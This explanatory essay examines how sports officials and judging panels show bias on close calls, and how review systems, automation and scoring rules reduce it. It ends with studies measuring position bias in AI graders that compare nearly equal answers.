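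The league asked Lawrence Pedowitz, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. The government had found no evidence that Donaghy ever intentionally made a ruling to help a bet, and Pedowitz concluded that he was "unable to contradict" this. The Washington Times (2008) reported a stronger conclusion, that he had found no evidence that Donaghy's calls affected the outcome of any game. The league itself stressed the difference in a 2019 statement, which appears in NBC Sports' *NBA emphasizes its investigation never concluded Tim Donaghy didn’t fix games*.

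Pedowitz's team examined Donaghy's calls and non-calls in 17 games. If a referee calls 15 fouls a game, 17 games give about 255 calls, enough to reliably detect a shift of about nine percentage points. One flipped call per game is a shift of just under seven points, which a test on 255 calls would miss more than 40% of the time. Yet one call can decide a bet when the score is close to the betting line, the margin by which the favourite has to win for a bet on it to pay. The team also judged whether each call was accurate, but that would expose only a referee whose calls looked wrong on video.

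In 2019, ESPN published an analysis of foul calls from 40 games. NBC Sports' *More evidence suggests disgraced NBA ref Tim Donaghy fixed games* reports that Donaghy's calls favoured the side with the heavier betting in 23 of 30 competitive games and neither side in four. According to Harvard Law School, ESPN put the odds against an unbiased referee making the same calls at 6,155 to 1.

Those odds describe how rarely a fair referee would produce such calls, not how likely it is that Donaghy was biased. They assume that a fair referee's calls have nothing to do with the betting. But Donaghy was good at predicting which team would do better than the betting line, and a team that is playing well may also draw more fouls. His calls could then have favoured his picks to some extent without any manipulation.

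The NBA objected that ESPN would not share its data and had left out violations, missed fouls and ten games that ESPN considered one-sided. The league tried to reproduce the result and found no meaningful pattern. Leaving out one-sided games is a particular weakness because a referee's calls help determine whether a game becomes one-sided, so the selection of games was not independent of the referee being tested.

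Even proof that Donaghy's calls were biased would not have shown intent. According to Griffin, a critic of the inquiry, Donaghy's sentencing memo acknowledged that his financial interest "might have subconsciously affected" his refereeing. Deliberate and unconscious favouritism can produce the same calls, so investigators need evidence from outside the game to tell them apart. Griffin points out in *A prelude to my formal analysis of the NBA’s Pedowitz Report* that Pedowitz had little such evidence. Donaghy and Jimmy Battista, the gambler who organised the scheme, declined to speak to Pedowitz's team, and the government would not share its unpublished evidence.

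## Do monitoring, video review and challenges reduce it?

Leagues have tried to limit bias by monitoring officials more closely, correcting some of their decisions during the match, and giving decisions to machines. Monitoring changes officials' incentives but doesn't reverse any calls. Correction changes results directly, though only for calls that someone reviews. Using a machine removes the official's judgment, but someone still has to choose the rule it applies.

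### Watching officials

Baseball umpires have worked under cameras for more than twenty years. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* cites research by Mills (2017) and others showing that pitch tracking changed how they called the strike zone. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Bradbury, who found some evidence that the QuesTec cameras made umpires shirk less but stressed that umpires also responded to instructions the league had already given. It also cites Flannagan and colleagues, who found that umpires' perception became more precise from season to season while their biases persisted.

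Practice and feedback can help an umpire make fewer random errors without removing a bias. The strike zone the umpire calls can still change with the count or the player.

Grading umpires on accuracy gives them little reason to remove a small bias. Suppose one called pitch in five is borderline and an umpire's bias changes the call on 1% of those. That affects one call in 500, and some of the changed calls will be correct by chance. QuesTec's standard, which allowed umpires to disagree with the cameras on up to 10% of calls, would not have detected a bias that small.

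Publicity about a particular bias is a more targeted kind of monitoring. Price and Wolfers' finding of racial bias among NBA referees became national news in May 2007. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) found that the bias continued after the period of the original study but disappeared after the news coverage. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* cites this as evidence that favouritism falls when referees become aware of it. The timing fits, but this was a single event that reached every NBA referee at once, so there were no uninformed referees for comparison. The effect may not have lasted, since Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found racial favouritism in the fouls that referees let pass between 2015 and 2019.

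### Baseball's challenge system

In 2026 Major League Baseball began correcting calls during games with its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask for a final ruling based on the tracking cameras. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, managers and other players may not take part. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning.

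The league could have automated every call, an option it had tested since 2019. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that players, managers and fans strongly preferred challenges in a 2024 league survey. Among fans, 47% wanted challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 (54%) of the calls. Blum reports that catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers watch the ball arrive from directly behind the plate, which probably helps. But batters and catchers may also differ in how sure they need to be before they challenge, so we can't tell from success rates alone who judges pitches more accurately.

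The 54% overstates the umpires' error rate, because players mostly challenge calls that look wrong. Lee and colleagues found that players challenged only 5% of the 146,725 calls they could have challenged. Data from South Korea's top league gives an idea of the error rate without this selection. In the last two seasons before automation, its umpires disagreed with the later automated zone on about 8.5% of called pitches, partly because the two zones differed.

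The success rate also depends on how willing players are to risk a challenge. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, with figures to mid-June, shows that teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. Umpires are unlikely to improve that much during a game. More likely, players challenge calls they are less sure about in late innings because an unused challenge is worth little once the game is nearly over. Success was also lower with the bases loaded (41%) than with the bases empty (55%), presumably because players are more willing to try a challenge they will probably lose when a lot depends on the call.

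### How many wrong calls do challenges correct?

In Lee and colleagues' data, about 31 called pitches per game pass within three inches of one edge of the zone, leaving out the corners. Umpires got about 20% of those wrong in 2026, or about six per game. Challenges overturned 2.3 calls per game over the whole zone, so by this rough estimate they corrected at most about two fifths of the errors.

Players were more likely to challenge a call that was wrong by a larger margin. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65% of the time. The cameras would overturn a call that was wrong by any margin, but a player has to suspect the error first, and players are least likely to do so on close calls because they can't see that a pitch missed by half an inch.

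Players also save challenges for later, so a serious error can stand while a trivial one is corrected. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a Kansas City batter, Starling Marte, who took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended. In another game, a Cincinnati batter successfully challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat with nobody on base.

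None of these analyses compares home and visiting teams. Lee and colleagues controlled for the half of the inning, which separates home pitchers from visiting ones, but they looked for changes only in the effects of the count, the players' status and the type of pitch. A simple calculation suggests that correcting two fifths of all errors would remove at most about two fifths of the home bias. If home pitchers get extra strikes on pitches outside the zone, and opponents successfully challenge the same share of wrong strikes whichever team is pitching, the home advantage on those pitches shrinks by that share. It would shrink less if the bias mainly affects calls too close for players to challenge.

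That calculation assumes umpires' calls stayed the same, but they changed in 2026. Umpires called a smaller strike zone than the trend since 2015 predicted, mostly because they called fewer strikes on pitches outside the official zone. For straight fastballs (four-seam fastballs), they wrongly called strikes on 25% of pitches just outside the zone, compared with an average of 42% in earlier seasons. Their error rate on pitches just inside the zone stayed at 15%. Differences between calls for star batters and for others narrowed, but the count still affected calls.

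The threat of a challenge may have caused these changes, but the league introduced a new official strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition but could not fully separate the two effects, because every umpire started under both rules at once. Their comparison of calls within games is more direct evidence that umpires react to correction. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game.

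Challenges can also give one team an advantage. By mid-June, the fielding side had turned 1,395 balls into strikes, while batters had turned 978 strikes into balls. This difference alone favours neither team, because both bat and field, but a team whose catcher judges the strike zone better gets more of the mistaken calls against it reversed. Michopoulos and colleagues (2026) also report that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. If an umpire becomes more careful with a team that can still challenge than with one that can't, the challenge system adds a small bias.

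### Reviews that reverse only clear errors

In football, a video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays and can advise the referee to change a decision. The VAR is meant to intervene only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed, and reviews mainly concern goals, penalties and red cards. According to Lee and colleagues, studies of VAR report that home bias fell but did not disappear.

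The model of near-ties shows why a partial reduction is likely. Suppose a grader adds a bonus of *b* to answer A, and a reviewer reverses the verdict only if the losing answer was better by more than *t*. Without review, the grader wrongly rejects B whenever B is better by less than *b*. If *b* is smaller than *t*, the reviewer reverses none of these verdicts. If *b* is larger, the reviewer reverses those with a gap above *t*. The share of verdicts that stay flipped is therefore about

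min(*b*, *t*) × *f*(0),

where *f*(0) again measures how common near-ties are.

If merit gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, a review threshold of five points has no effect on a two-point bias. With an eight-point bias, it reduces the share of flipped verdicts from about 16% to 10% and cuts the loss of quality by about 60%. So review can reduce the effect of a large bias to that of a five-point bias, but no further. The verdicts that remain flipped are the ones that lose the user the least quality, and they all still go to A.

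Review is somewhat more useful than this because real officials also misperceive things. A referee may think a challenge was borderline when it was plainly a foul, and let a small preference for the home team decide. The resulting error is large, so a replay will expose it. Suppose a grader typically misreads the gap between each pair by about five points. A five-point review threshold would then remove about 30% of the effect of a small bias, because about 30% of the pairs that look level to the grader are actually more than five points apart.

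The same reasoning applies to penalties. In Morabito and Scoppa's example, a referee must be 60% sure to give the first penalty but only 40% sure to then give one to the other team. A VAR who intervened only when 90% sure of a mistake would correct the resulting errors when the replay was clear, but not when the incident still looked doubtful in slow motion.

VAR does not cover stoppage time, so it cannot undo the extra seconds that referees give trailing home teams, especially big clubs, however low the threshold for intervening.

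Cricket's threshold for overturning a "leg before wicket" decision depends on how much of the ball would have hit the stumps, the three upright posts behind the batter. A batter is out this way if the ball hits the leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps. Teams can ask for a review, in which a tracking system predicts the ball's path. If the prediction shows the ball missing the stumps, the batter is not out. If it shows at least half of the ball hitting them, this part of the test goes against the batter. If it shows less than half hitting them, the result is "umpire's call" and the original decision stands. Umpires can therefore give different decisions on two identical deliveries, and review can leave both in place.

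The umpire keeps the decision in a strip along each side of the stumps that is half a cricket ball wide, or about 3.6 centimetres. Chen and colleagues used almost the same margin to class a baseball pitch as ambiguous. An umpire who always favoured the home bowlers inside the strip would not have those decisions overturned on review. There is a good reason for the rule, because the system predicts where the ball would have gone, and a prediction is less certain than a measurement. But that uncertainty justifies having some way to settle doubtful cases, and leaving them to the umpire is only one option.

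Umpire's call lets a biased umpire favour one side within the protected strip without being overturned, but not every umpire will do so. The returning home umpires whom Chowdhury and colleagues studied did not favour their own side, even though umpire's call was in force. Broadcasts show the ball's predicted path for every reviewed decision, including those that stand, so anyone who kept a record could detect bias inside the strip.

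### What review did to tennis umpires

Officials may make different calls when they expect a review. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, using data from men's professional tennis, where players gained the right to challenge line calls in 2006. The Hawk-Eye camera system records where each ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Some tournaments were already recording with it before challenges were introduced, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard in both periods. They compared 109 matches from before the change with 589 from after, and used challenge records to recover the officials' original calls.

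Once a machine could correct them, officials' error rate on balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line fell by 1.1 percentage points, from about 14%. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the fall could be chance, but the result doesn't support the worry that officials become careless when their calls can be corrected.

On the closest calls, however, officials moved toward calling the ball in. When a ball landed out by less than 20 millimetres, they became 8.6 percentage points more likely to call it in by mistake, up from about 25%. When it landed in by less than 20 millimetres, they became 4.1 points less likely to call it out by mistake. For serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points, from 32%.

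Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because those are more awkward to correct. When an official wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge usually just gives the point to the player who challenged. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if a challenge overturns it, the chair umpire has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball. The umpire then either awards the point or has it replayed, and one of the players is likely to object.

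How officials reacted to being corrected fits this account. After an "out" call was reversed, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after a challenge upheld one. A reversed "in" call shifted their later calls 6.7 points toward "out", though that estimate is less certain. The comparison between tournaments is limited because only seven of the 35 took place before review was introduced. Among events that appear in both periods, the shift between periods was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

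It is harder to say whether the officials became more biased. Before review, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls for every 100 balls near a line. Under review, they made 6.3 and 6.2. The shift toward "in" made the two error rates almost equal, and may have offset an earlier bias toward "out". Calling more close balls in can also help players who aim for the lines, even when officials favour no one in particular.

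Players' challenges then corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls. That left 9.0 errors per 100 close balls, compared with 13.9 before review. Corrections account for about 70% of this improvement, and the rest came from officials making fewer errors themselves. On Almog and colleagues' figures, the change in how officials made calls increased the value of review if the two kinds of error are equally harmful, but reduced it if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

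### Replacing the official

Electronic line calling, which the men's tennis tour adopted at all its tournaments in 2025, makes every line call automatically. This removes the incentive to prefer "in" or "out" and most of the arguments about replaying points. The chair umpire still decides whether a ball bounced twice, whether a player hindered the opponent and when to penalise slow play, so electronic line calling doesn't reduce any favouritism in those decisions.

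South Korea's top baseball league fully automated ball and strike calls in 2024. A system measures each pitch and relays the call to the umpire through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* compared calls before and after the change. On pitches near the edge, human umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Both effects disappeared with automation, whereas in the American league the count still affected calls after challenges were introduced. Korean catchers could also no longer win strikes by framing pitches, and star batters lost a small advantage worth about one run a season. The data showed no favouritism toward home teams before the change, so we can't use it to estimate how much home bias automation would remove.

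The Korean machine applies the same rule to every player, but the rule affects them differently because its strike zone rises more with the batter's height than the umpires' zone did. For each extra centimetre of height, the share of high pitches called strikes rose by 0.75 percentage points more under the machine than under umpires. Few pitches are high enough to be affected, and the effect on results was close to zero.

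Small choices in the rule can still change more calls than a biased umpire would. The league's published rules don't make clear whether a pitch is a strike when only part of the ball touches the zone. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* compared both readings with the system's actual calls. Counting any contact as a strike reproduced 98.6% of them, and requiring the whole ball to be inside reproduced 93.0%, so the choice affects more than one called pitch in twenty. In 2025 the league also lowered the whole zone by 0.6% of the batter's height, about a centimetre. The people who make these choices also have discretion, but they use it before the game, and the resulting rule applies to both teams.

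## What do judging panels and their scoring rules prevent?

In figure skating, ski jumping and gymnastics, several judges mark the same performance, and a rule combines their marks into one score. The other marks dilute any one judge's bias, and researchers can compare that judge's marks with them. A panel does not guarantee fairness, since the points decisions that favour local boxers also come from several officials.

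The most studied bias in these sports is national bias, in which judges give higher marks to athletes from their own country. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 publications on it. In studies that used comparable units, the bonus for compatriots was 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the marks that different judges give the same performance. In ski jumping that standard deviation is about 0.3 points, according to Science Norway, and judges from one country gave their compatriots an extra 0.22 points. So the bonus is usually smaller than the ordinary disagreement between honest judges, and it can rarely be detected from a single mark.

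Braeunig describes work on Olympic skating in which Campbell and Galbraith suggest how such a bonus could arise. A judge who hesitates between two adjacent marks might give a compatriot the higher one but choose at random for other skaters. If marks go up in tenths, the compatriot gains an average of 0.05 points each time the judge hesitates, even though the judge could defend every mark.

The wider evidence that bias is limited to close calls is mixed. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that judges appear to vary their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the marking is. But Braeunig notes that most claims about subjective marking rest on comparing two estimates without testing the difference, and two studies found no significant difference. Seven studies also found no sign that higher stakes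 increase the bias.

### Who chooses the judges?

Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, a summary for general readers, that the international ski federation picks the Olympic ski jumping judges and tends to choose the least biased. In figure skating, each national federation picks its own judges and tends to choose the most biased.

Ski jumping judges were less biased at minor competitions than at major ones, apparently because they did not want to reduce their chances of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges were more biased at minor competitions, perhaps because their federations were watching. Central selection therefore has a weakness, because judges who behave well to be selected have less reason to do so afterward.

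The other judges on the panel also reacted differently in the two sports. A ski jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher mark from that judge and slightly lower marks from the other four, which cancelled the advantage. If the compatriot adds 0.2 points, the others need to take off only 0.05 each to cancel it. A skater with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks from the other judges too. Zitzewitz interprets this as vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters, and thinks it accounts for most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge.

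Judges might also raise their marks to avoid standing out from a colleague. Braeunig reports a similar pattern in dressage, for which researchers proposed that explanation. Zitzewitz also found that skaters gained from having compatriots on the panels of other events. A wish to fit in doesn't easily explain that, because those compatriots were marking different skaters.

Braeunig doubts that vote trading adds much. Zitzewitz later estimated the total effect of a compatriot judge in skating at 13.7% to 17.8% of the standard deviation between judges, which is no more than other studies have found for the compatriot's own bias. But this comparison may be misleading if his estimate describes the panel's average score. One judge in nine with a bias of 50% of a standard deviation would raise that average by less than 6% of a standard deviation, so the rest would have to come from the other judges.

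The ski jumping result is less secure. According to Braeunig, a later study found that the evidence that judges react to each other weakened considerably once it accounted for home advantage. Another found that ski jumping judges reinforced a colleague's bias, but only at events without spectators. Skating and ski jumping also differ in many ways besides how they choose judges, so comparing them can't show that central selection caused the difference.

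### Hiding which judge gave which mark

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair to the gold medal in figure skating. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said her federation had pressured her to favour the Russians, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts. The International Skating Union (ISU) suspended her, and the Canadians received gold medals as well.

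The ISU responded by hiding which judge had given which mark. Its argument resembled the case for a secret ballot. A judge who has agreed to trade votes can break the agreement undetected, so such agreements are worth less. But secrecy also prevents journalists, rivals and researchers from catching a biased judge.

Zitzewitz could still compare skaters' scores at events with and without a compatriot on the panel. He estimates that bias grew by about 20% after the marks became anonymous, and concludes that openness works better. The ISU also changed the size of the panels and the scoring system, among other things, in the same period, so secrecy may not have caused all of the increase. Braeunig instead measures the compatriot effect relative to how much judges disagreed, and reports that it was 17.8% under the old scoring system and 13.7% under the new one. Both results can be right if disagreement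 between judges grew faster than the bias.

The ISU also began dropping the marks of three of the 12 judges, chosen at random. This does not reduce bias on average, because a biased judge's mark is as likely to be kept as any other, and it adds noise. The random selection typically moves the average mark by one sixth of the standard deviation between judges, which can reverse a near-tie. Zitzewitz mentions a case in which the statistician Jay Emerson found that the random selection had changed who won a medal.

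The ISU made judges' marks public again before the 2016–17 season, and the bias remained. BuzzFeed News' *How Figure Skating Judges May Have Shaped The Olympic Podium* (2018) found that judges at the 2018 Olympics strongly favored skaters from their own countries, which may have affected the standings in at least two cases. National federations still chose the judges, and Tim Gerber, a former US national-level skater, told BuzzFeed News that a federation will replace a judge whose marks it dislikes. Published marks help outsiders detect bias, but they also let a federation check whether its judge was loyal.

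### What happens when the highest and lowest marks are dropped?

Many sports use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme marks and averages the rest. Suppose nine judges mark a skater, and eight honestly give 7.0, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6, 7.8 and 8.0. The ninth thinks the performance is worth 7.4 but wants the skater to win. The table shows how much the final score rises if this judge gives a believable 8.0 or a blatant 10 instead of 7.4.

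| Ninth judge's mark | Plain mean | Highest and lowest dropped | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.29 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

Trimming removes most of the benefit of giving a 10, but it makes the believable 8.0 slightly more effective than under a plain mean. Without the bias, the rule would have dropped the honest 8.0 as the highest mark. The biased mark means that two marks are 8.0 or higher, and the rule drops only one. An 8.0 therefore replaces a 7.4 among the seven marks that count, which raises their average by 0.6/7.

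The biased judge can also mark down a rival. If the rival deserves the same marks as the favored skater and the judge gives 7.0 instead of 7.4, the rival's trimmed mean falls by 0.06. Together, the two biased marks put the skaters 0.14 points apart. Both marks are within the range that the honest judges used.

Dropping two marks at each end would not help much here, since the judge could still raise the score by 0.08. Dropping two helps more if two judges cooperate. Suppose the judge who gave 7.5 changes that mark to 10 as well. If the panel drops one mark at each end, one of the tens still counts and the score rises by 0.44. Dropping two at each end limits the rise to 0.18.

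Trimming can also discard useful information. If only one judge notices a mistake, that judge's low mark is the most accurate on the panel, but the rule drops it. Zitzewitz concluded that both skating and ski jumping trimmed too aggressively, and that this may have encouraged vote trading in skating. A judge whose generous mark won't count has more reason to look for allies on the panel.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

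In February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won Olympic gold in ice dance, beating the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points (Michigan Public, 2026). The French judge put the French couple 7.71 points ahead in the free dance, the second of the event's two parts. Newser's *Figure Skating Has a Judging Controversy* reports that this was by far the largest gap on the nine-member panel.

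Skating drops the highest and lowest marks separately for each technical element and each artistic component. A gap of nearly eight points can therefore be made up of many smaller differences, some of which still count after the trimming. The Express Tribune (2026) notes that the French judge's total for the French couple was only the second-highest they received.

According to Newsday (2026), the Americans would have won if the French judge's marks had not counted. A rough check suggests that removing those marks from the free dance alone would not have changed the result. The French couple won both parts and led by 1.43 points overall. With plain averages, removing the judge's 7.71-point gap between the couples in the free dance would have reduced that lead by 0.8 to 1.0 points. But the judge also favoured the French by a wide margin in the first part, and trimming changes the arithmetic,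 so the claim may well be right.

Even if removing the French judge's scores would change the winner, that would not prove that bias decided the gold medal. Newser reports that the American judge also gave the American skaters notably high marks, so removing only the French judge would tilt the panel toward the Americans. The ISU defended the judging and said a range of scores is normal.

The wider pattern is easier to establish than the effect on one medal. Lev Akabas of the sports business publication Sportico analysed all the skating events at these Olympics. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports that 49 of the 59 judges who marked their own country's skaters favoured them. According to KFGO, the average bonus was 1.93 points in short programs and 3.34 in long ones. In a plain average of nine judges, those two bonuses together would add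 about 0.6 points to a skater's total, which is enough to decide a closer contest but less than half the margin in the ice dance.

### Measuring gymnastics judges against the panel

Gymnastics has more detailed evidence on how a judge's bias compares with ordinary error. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analysed marks from 21 international competitions. It used the median of the judges' marks as each routine's reference score, and adjusted for judges who were generous or strict with everyone.

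Judges make smaller errors on better routines. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of their errors is 0.24 points for a routine worth 8.0 and 0.15 for one worth 9.0. Heiniger and Mercier therefore measured national bias as a multiple of the usual error. The bias was 0.43 in men's artistic gymnastics and 0.28 in women's, while trampoline and acrobatic gymnastics judges showed none. For the top eight finalists, the figures rose to 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women.

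In points, the men's bias hardly changes as routines get better. A bias of 0.43 on an 8.0 routine and a bias of 0.68 on a 9.0 routine are both worth 0.10 points. Heiniger and Mercier write that judges "bend the rules further when it counts", but judges mark in steps of a tenth, so a constant habit of adding one step for a compatriot could produce much the same pattern. That extra tenth would still matter more in finals, where the gymnasts' scores are closer together.

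The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) uses a similar method to monitor its judges. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, describe a program that flags a mark if its distance from the reference score is greater than

max(2 × σ × *M*, 0.1),

where σ is the usual error for a routine of that quality and *M* is the judge's own typical error relative to other judges. *M* is about 1 for an average judge, so on a 9.0 routine the program flags marks that are more than 0.3 points off. A more accurate judge has a lower threshold, but never below 0.1. The program will therefore never flag a bonus of one tenth, however often the judge gives it. To find that bias, the FIG has to add up a judge's marks for compatriots over many routines.

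### Keeping compatriots off the panel

A sport can also avoid the problem by choosing judges who have no compatriot in the contest. The FIG does this in finals on a single apparatus, such as the rings or the vault. In Heiniger and Mercier's data, compatriots marked only 4 of 740 performances in those finals. All-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, need too many judges to exclude every compatriot, and compatriots marked 330 of 1,990 performances.

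Leaving out the compatriots' marks changed the final ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, and in one case changed who won a medal. Bias may not have caused all of those changes, because removing a neutral judge's marks would also reorder some gymnasts with nearly equal scores. Heiniger and Mercier did not compare the two.

One of the four exceptions in the apparatus finals shows how a safeguard can go wrong. The FIG appointed two reference judges in addition to the regular panel and gave their marks more weight if they disagreed strongly with the panel. One reference judge raised a compatriot's final score by 0.267 points, though the gymnast still finished last. Mercier and Heiniger found that reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary ones, and recommended giving every judge equal power.

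Using neutral judges removes the motive to favour a compatriot, whereas averaging marks only dilutes its effect. International cricket brought in neutral umpires for the same reason. But neutral judges can still have other motives. Le Gougne was neutral in the contest between the Russian and Canadian pairs. She later withdrew her admission, and Braeunig reports that analyses of the marks found no direct evidence of misconduct, so the marks alone would not have exposed her.

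### When the judges share a bias

Averaging works well when judges' errors are independent or their biases point in different directions. If all the judges give one athlete the same bonus, the mean, trimmed mean and median all contain the whole bonus. A larger panel then makes the wrong result more likely in a near-tie, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes let the better athlete win.

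Suppose gymnast A deserves 9.00 and gymnast B deserves 9.05, and each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the scores are simply averaged, a fair panel of nine wrongly puts A first 24% of the time. That rises to 29% if one judge gives A a bonus of 0.1, and to 76% if all nine do. A single judge with the same bias would put A first 59% of the time.

Judges from different countries don't share a national bias, but they may share other biases. Mercier and Heiniger cite research showing that skating judges overrate athletes with a good reputation, and that gymnasts in experiments got better marks when they performed last than first. Judges who saw their colleagues' marks also adjusted their own to be closer, so nine marks may provide much less information than nine independent opinions would. A panel of related AI graders could have the same weakness.

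The median can't reveal a bias that the judges share, because it contains the bias too. If nearly every judge overrates a famous gymnast, a judge who doesn't will look inaccurate. The FIG sometimes obtains an outside standard by asking other experts to mark a video after the competition. Mercier and Heiniger warn that these marks can also be biased if the experts know who was on the original panel and what marks they gave.

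## How do AI graders behave when two answers are nearly equal?

The order in which an AI grader reads two answers should not affect which one it picks. If it picks the first answer both before and after the two are swapped, one of those verdicts is wrong unless the answers are equally good. This test works even when nobody knows which answer is better.

A grader can also choose the same slot twice by chance. One that tossed a coin would do so in half of all pairs, picking the first slot twice about as often as the second. Position bias makes one of these outcomes more common than the other.

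### The first tests of position bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues created near-ties by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-bench twice. They then asked three AI graders to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of the pairs, partly because it preferred the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56%, and when it still showed a bias, it more often favoured the second answer.

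The graders always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but when the answers were nearly equal, they often chose one based on its position.

This experiment had no clearly unequal pairs for comparison, but Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters about 70% of the time when two chatbots were evenly matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. This pattern does not by itself show bias, and neither does umpires' lower accuracy on ambiguous pitches.

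In *Judging the Judges* (2024), which shares its title with the gymnastics paper, Shi, Ma and colleagues had 15 AI graders compare pairs of answers in both orders, using answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks. How consistently a grader chose the same answer in both orders depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and hardly at all on their length. The direction of the position bias, toward the first answer or the second, varied between tasks, even for the same grader.

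Their measure of the quality gap weakens the first finding. For each model, they calculated

gap = |*w* − ½|,

where *w* is the share of comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent. A tie counted as half a win, and so did a verdict that changed with the order. Suppose a model gives the better answer to all ten questions. A grader without position bias would give it a gap of 0.5, but a grader that went by position on five of the questions would give it only 0.25. With this formula, the gap can never be more than half the consistency rate, so a gap of 0.4 is possible only if at least 80% of the verdicts are consistent. Position bias therefore makes the answers look closer than they are, and some of the correlation would appear even if true quality had no effect.

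Shi and colleagues also found more position bias on comparisons where many graders disagreed. This is somewhat better evidence because it doesn't rely on one grader's verdicts. But graders that lean toward opposite positions will disagree whatever the quality of the answers.

### Swapping the order for newer graders

Later models still fail the swap test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B's rate is higher than random guessing would produce, so noise alone can't explain it.

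Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, which left pairs that were very similar in length and content. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons.

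Four AI graders each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. They picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the grader and on whether the prompt put the article before or after the summaries.

| Grader | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
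|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the graders favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly preferred the first slot in one layout and the second slot in the other. Calling such a model biased toward the first answer would be misleading without a description of the prompt's layout.

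The table also helps to separate bias from noise. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot both times in 136 pairs and the second slot both times in 148, a difference that could easily be chance. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times in 627 pairs and the second slot both times in 12, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

### Letting the grader answer "equal"

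A grader that can't separate two summaries might do better if it could call them equal. When Zarei and colleagues allowed "equal" as an answer, the graders chose the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight cases. But they often answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. If these mixed verdicts are also counted, inconsistency rose in six of the eight cases. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, inconsistency rose from 27% of pairs to 39%. It chose the same slot in both orders for 13% of pairs and answered "equal" in only one order for 26%. Changing a win to a tie is a milder inconsistency than changing it to a loss, so the total overstates the problem.

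DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered "equal", but the new instruction allowing that answer still changed its choices between the summaries. When the article came first, its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%.

The "equal" option worked better when the graders judged four criteria separately and first wrote an assessment of each summary. Together, the assessments and the option reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. The graders then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. In most of the others, they answered "equal" both times.

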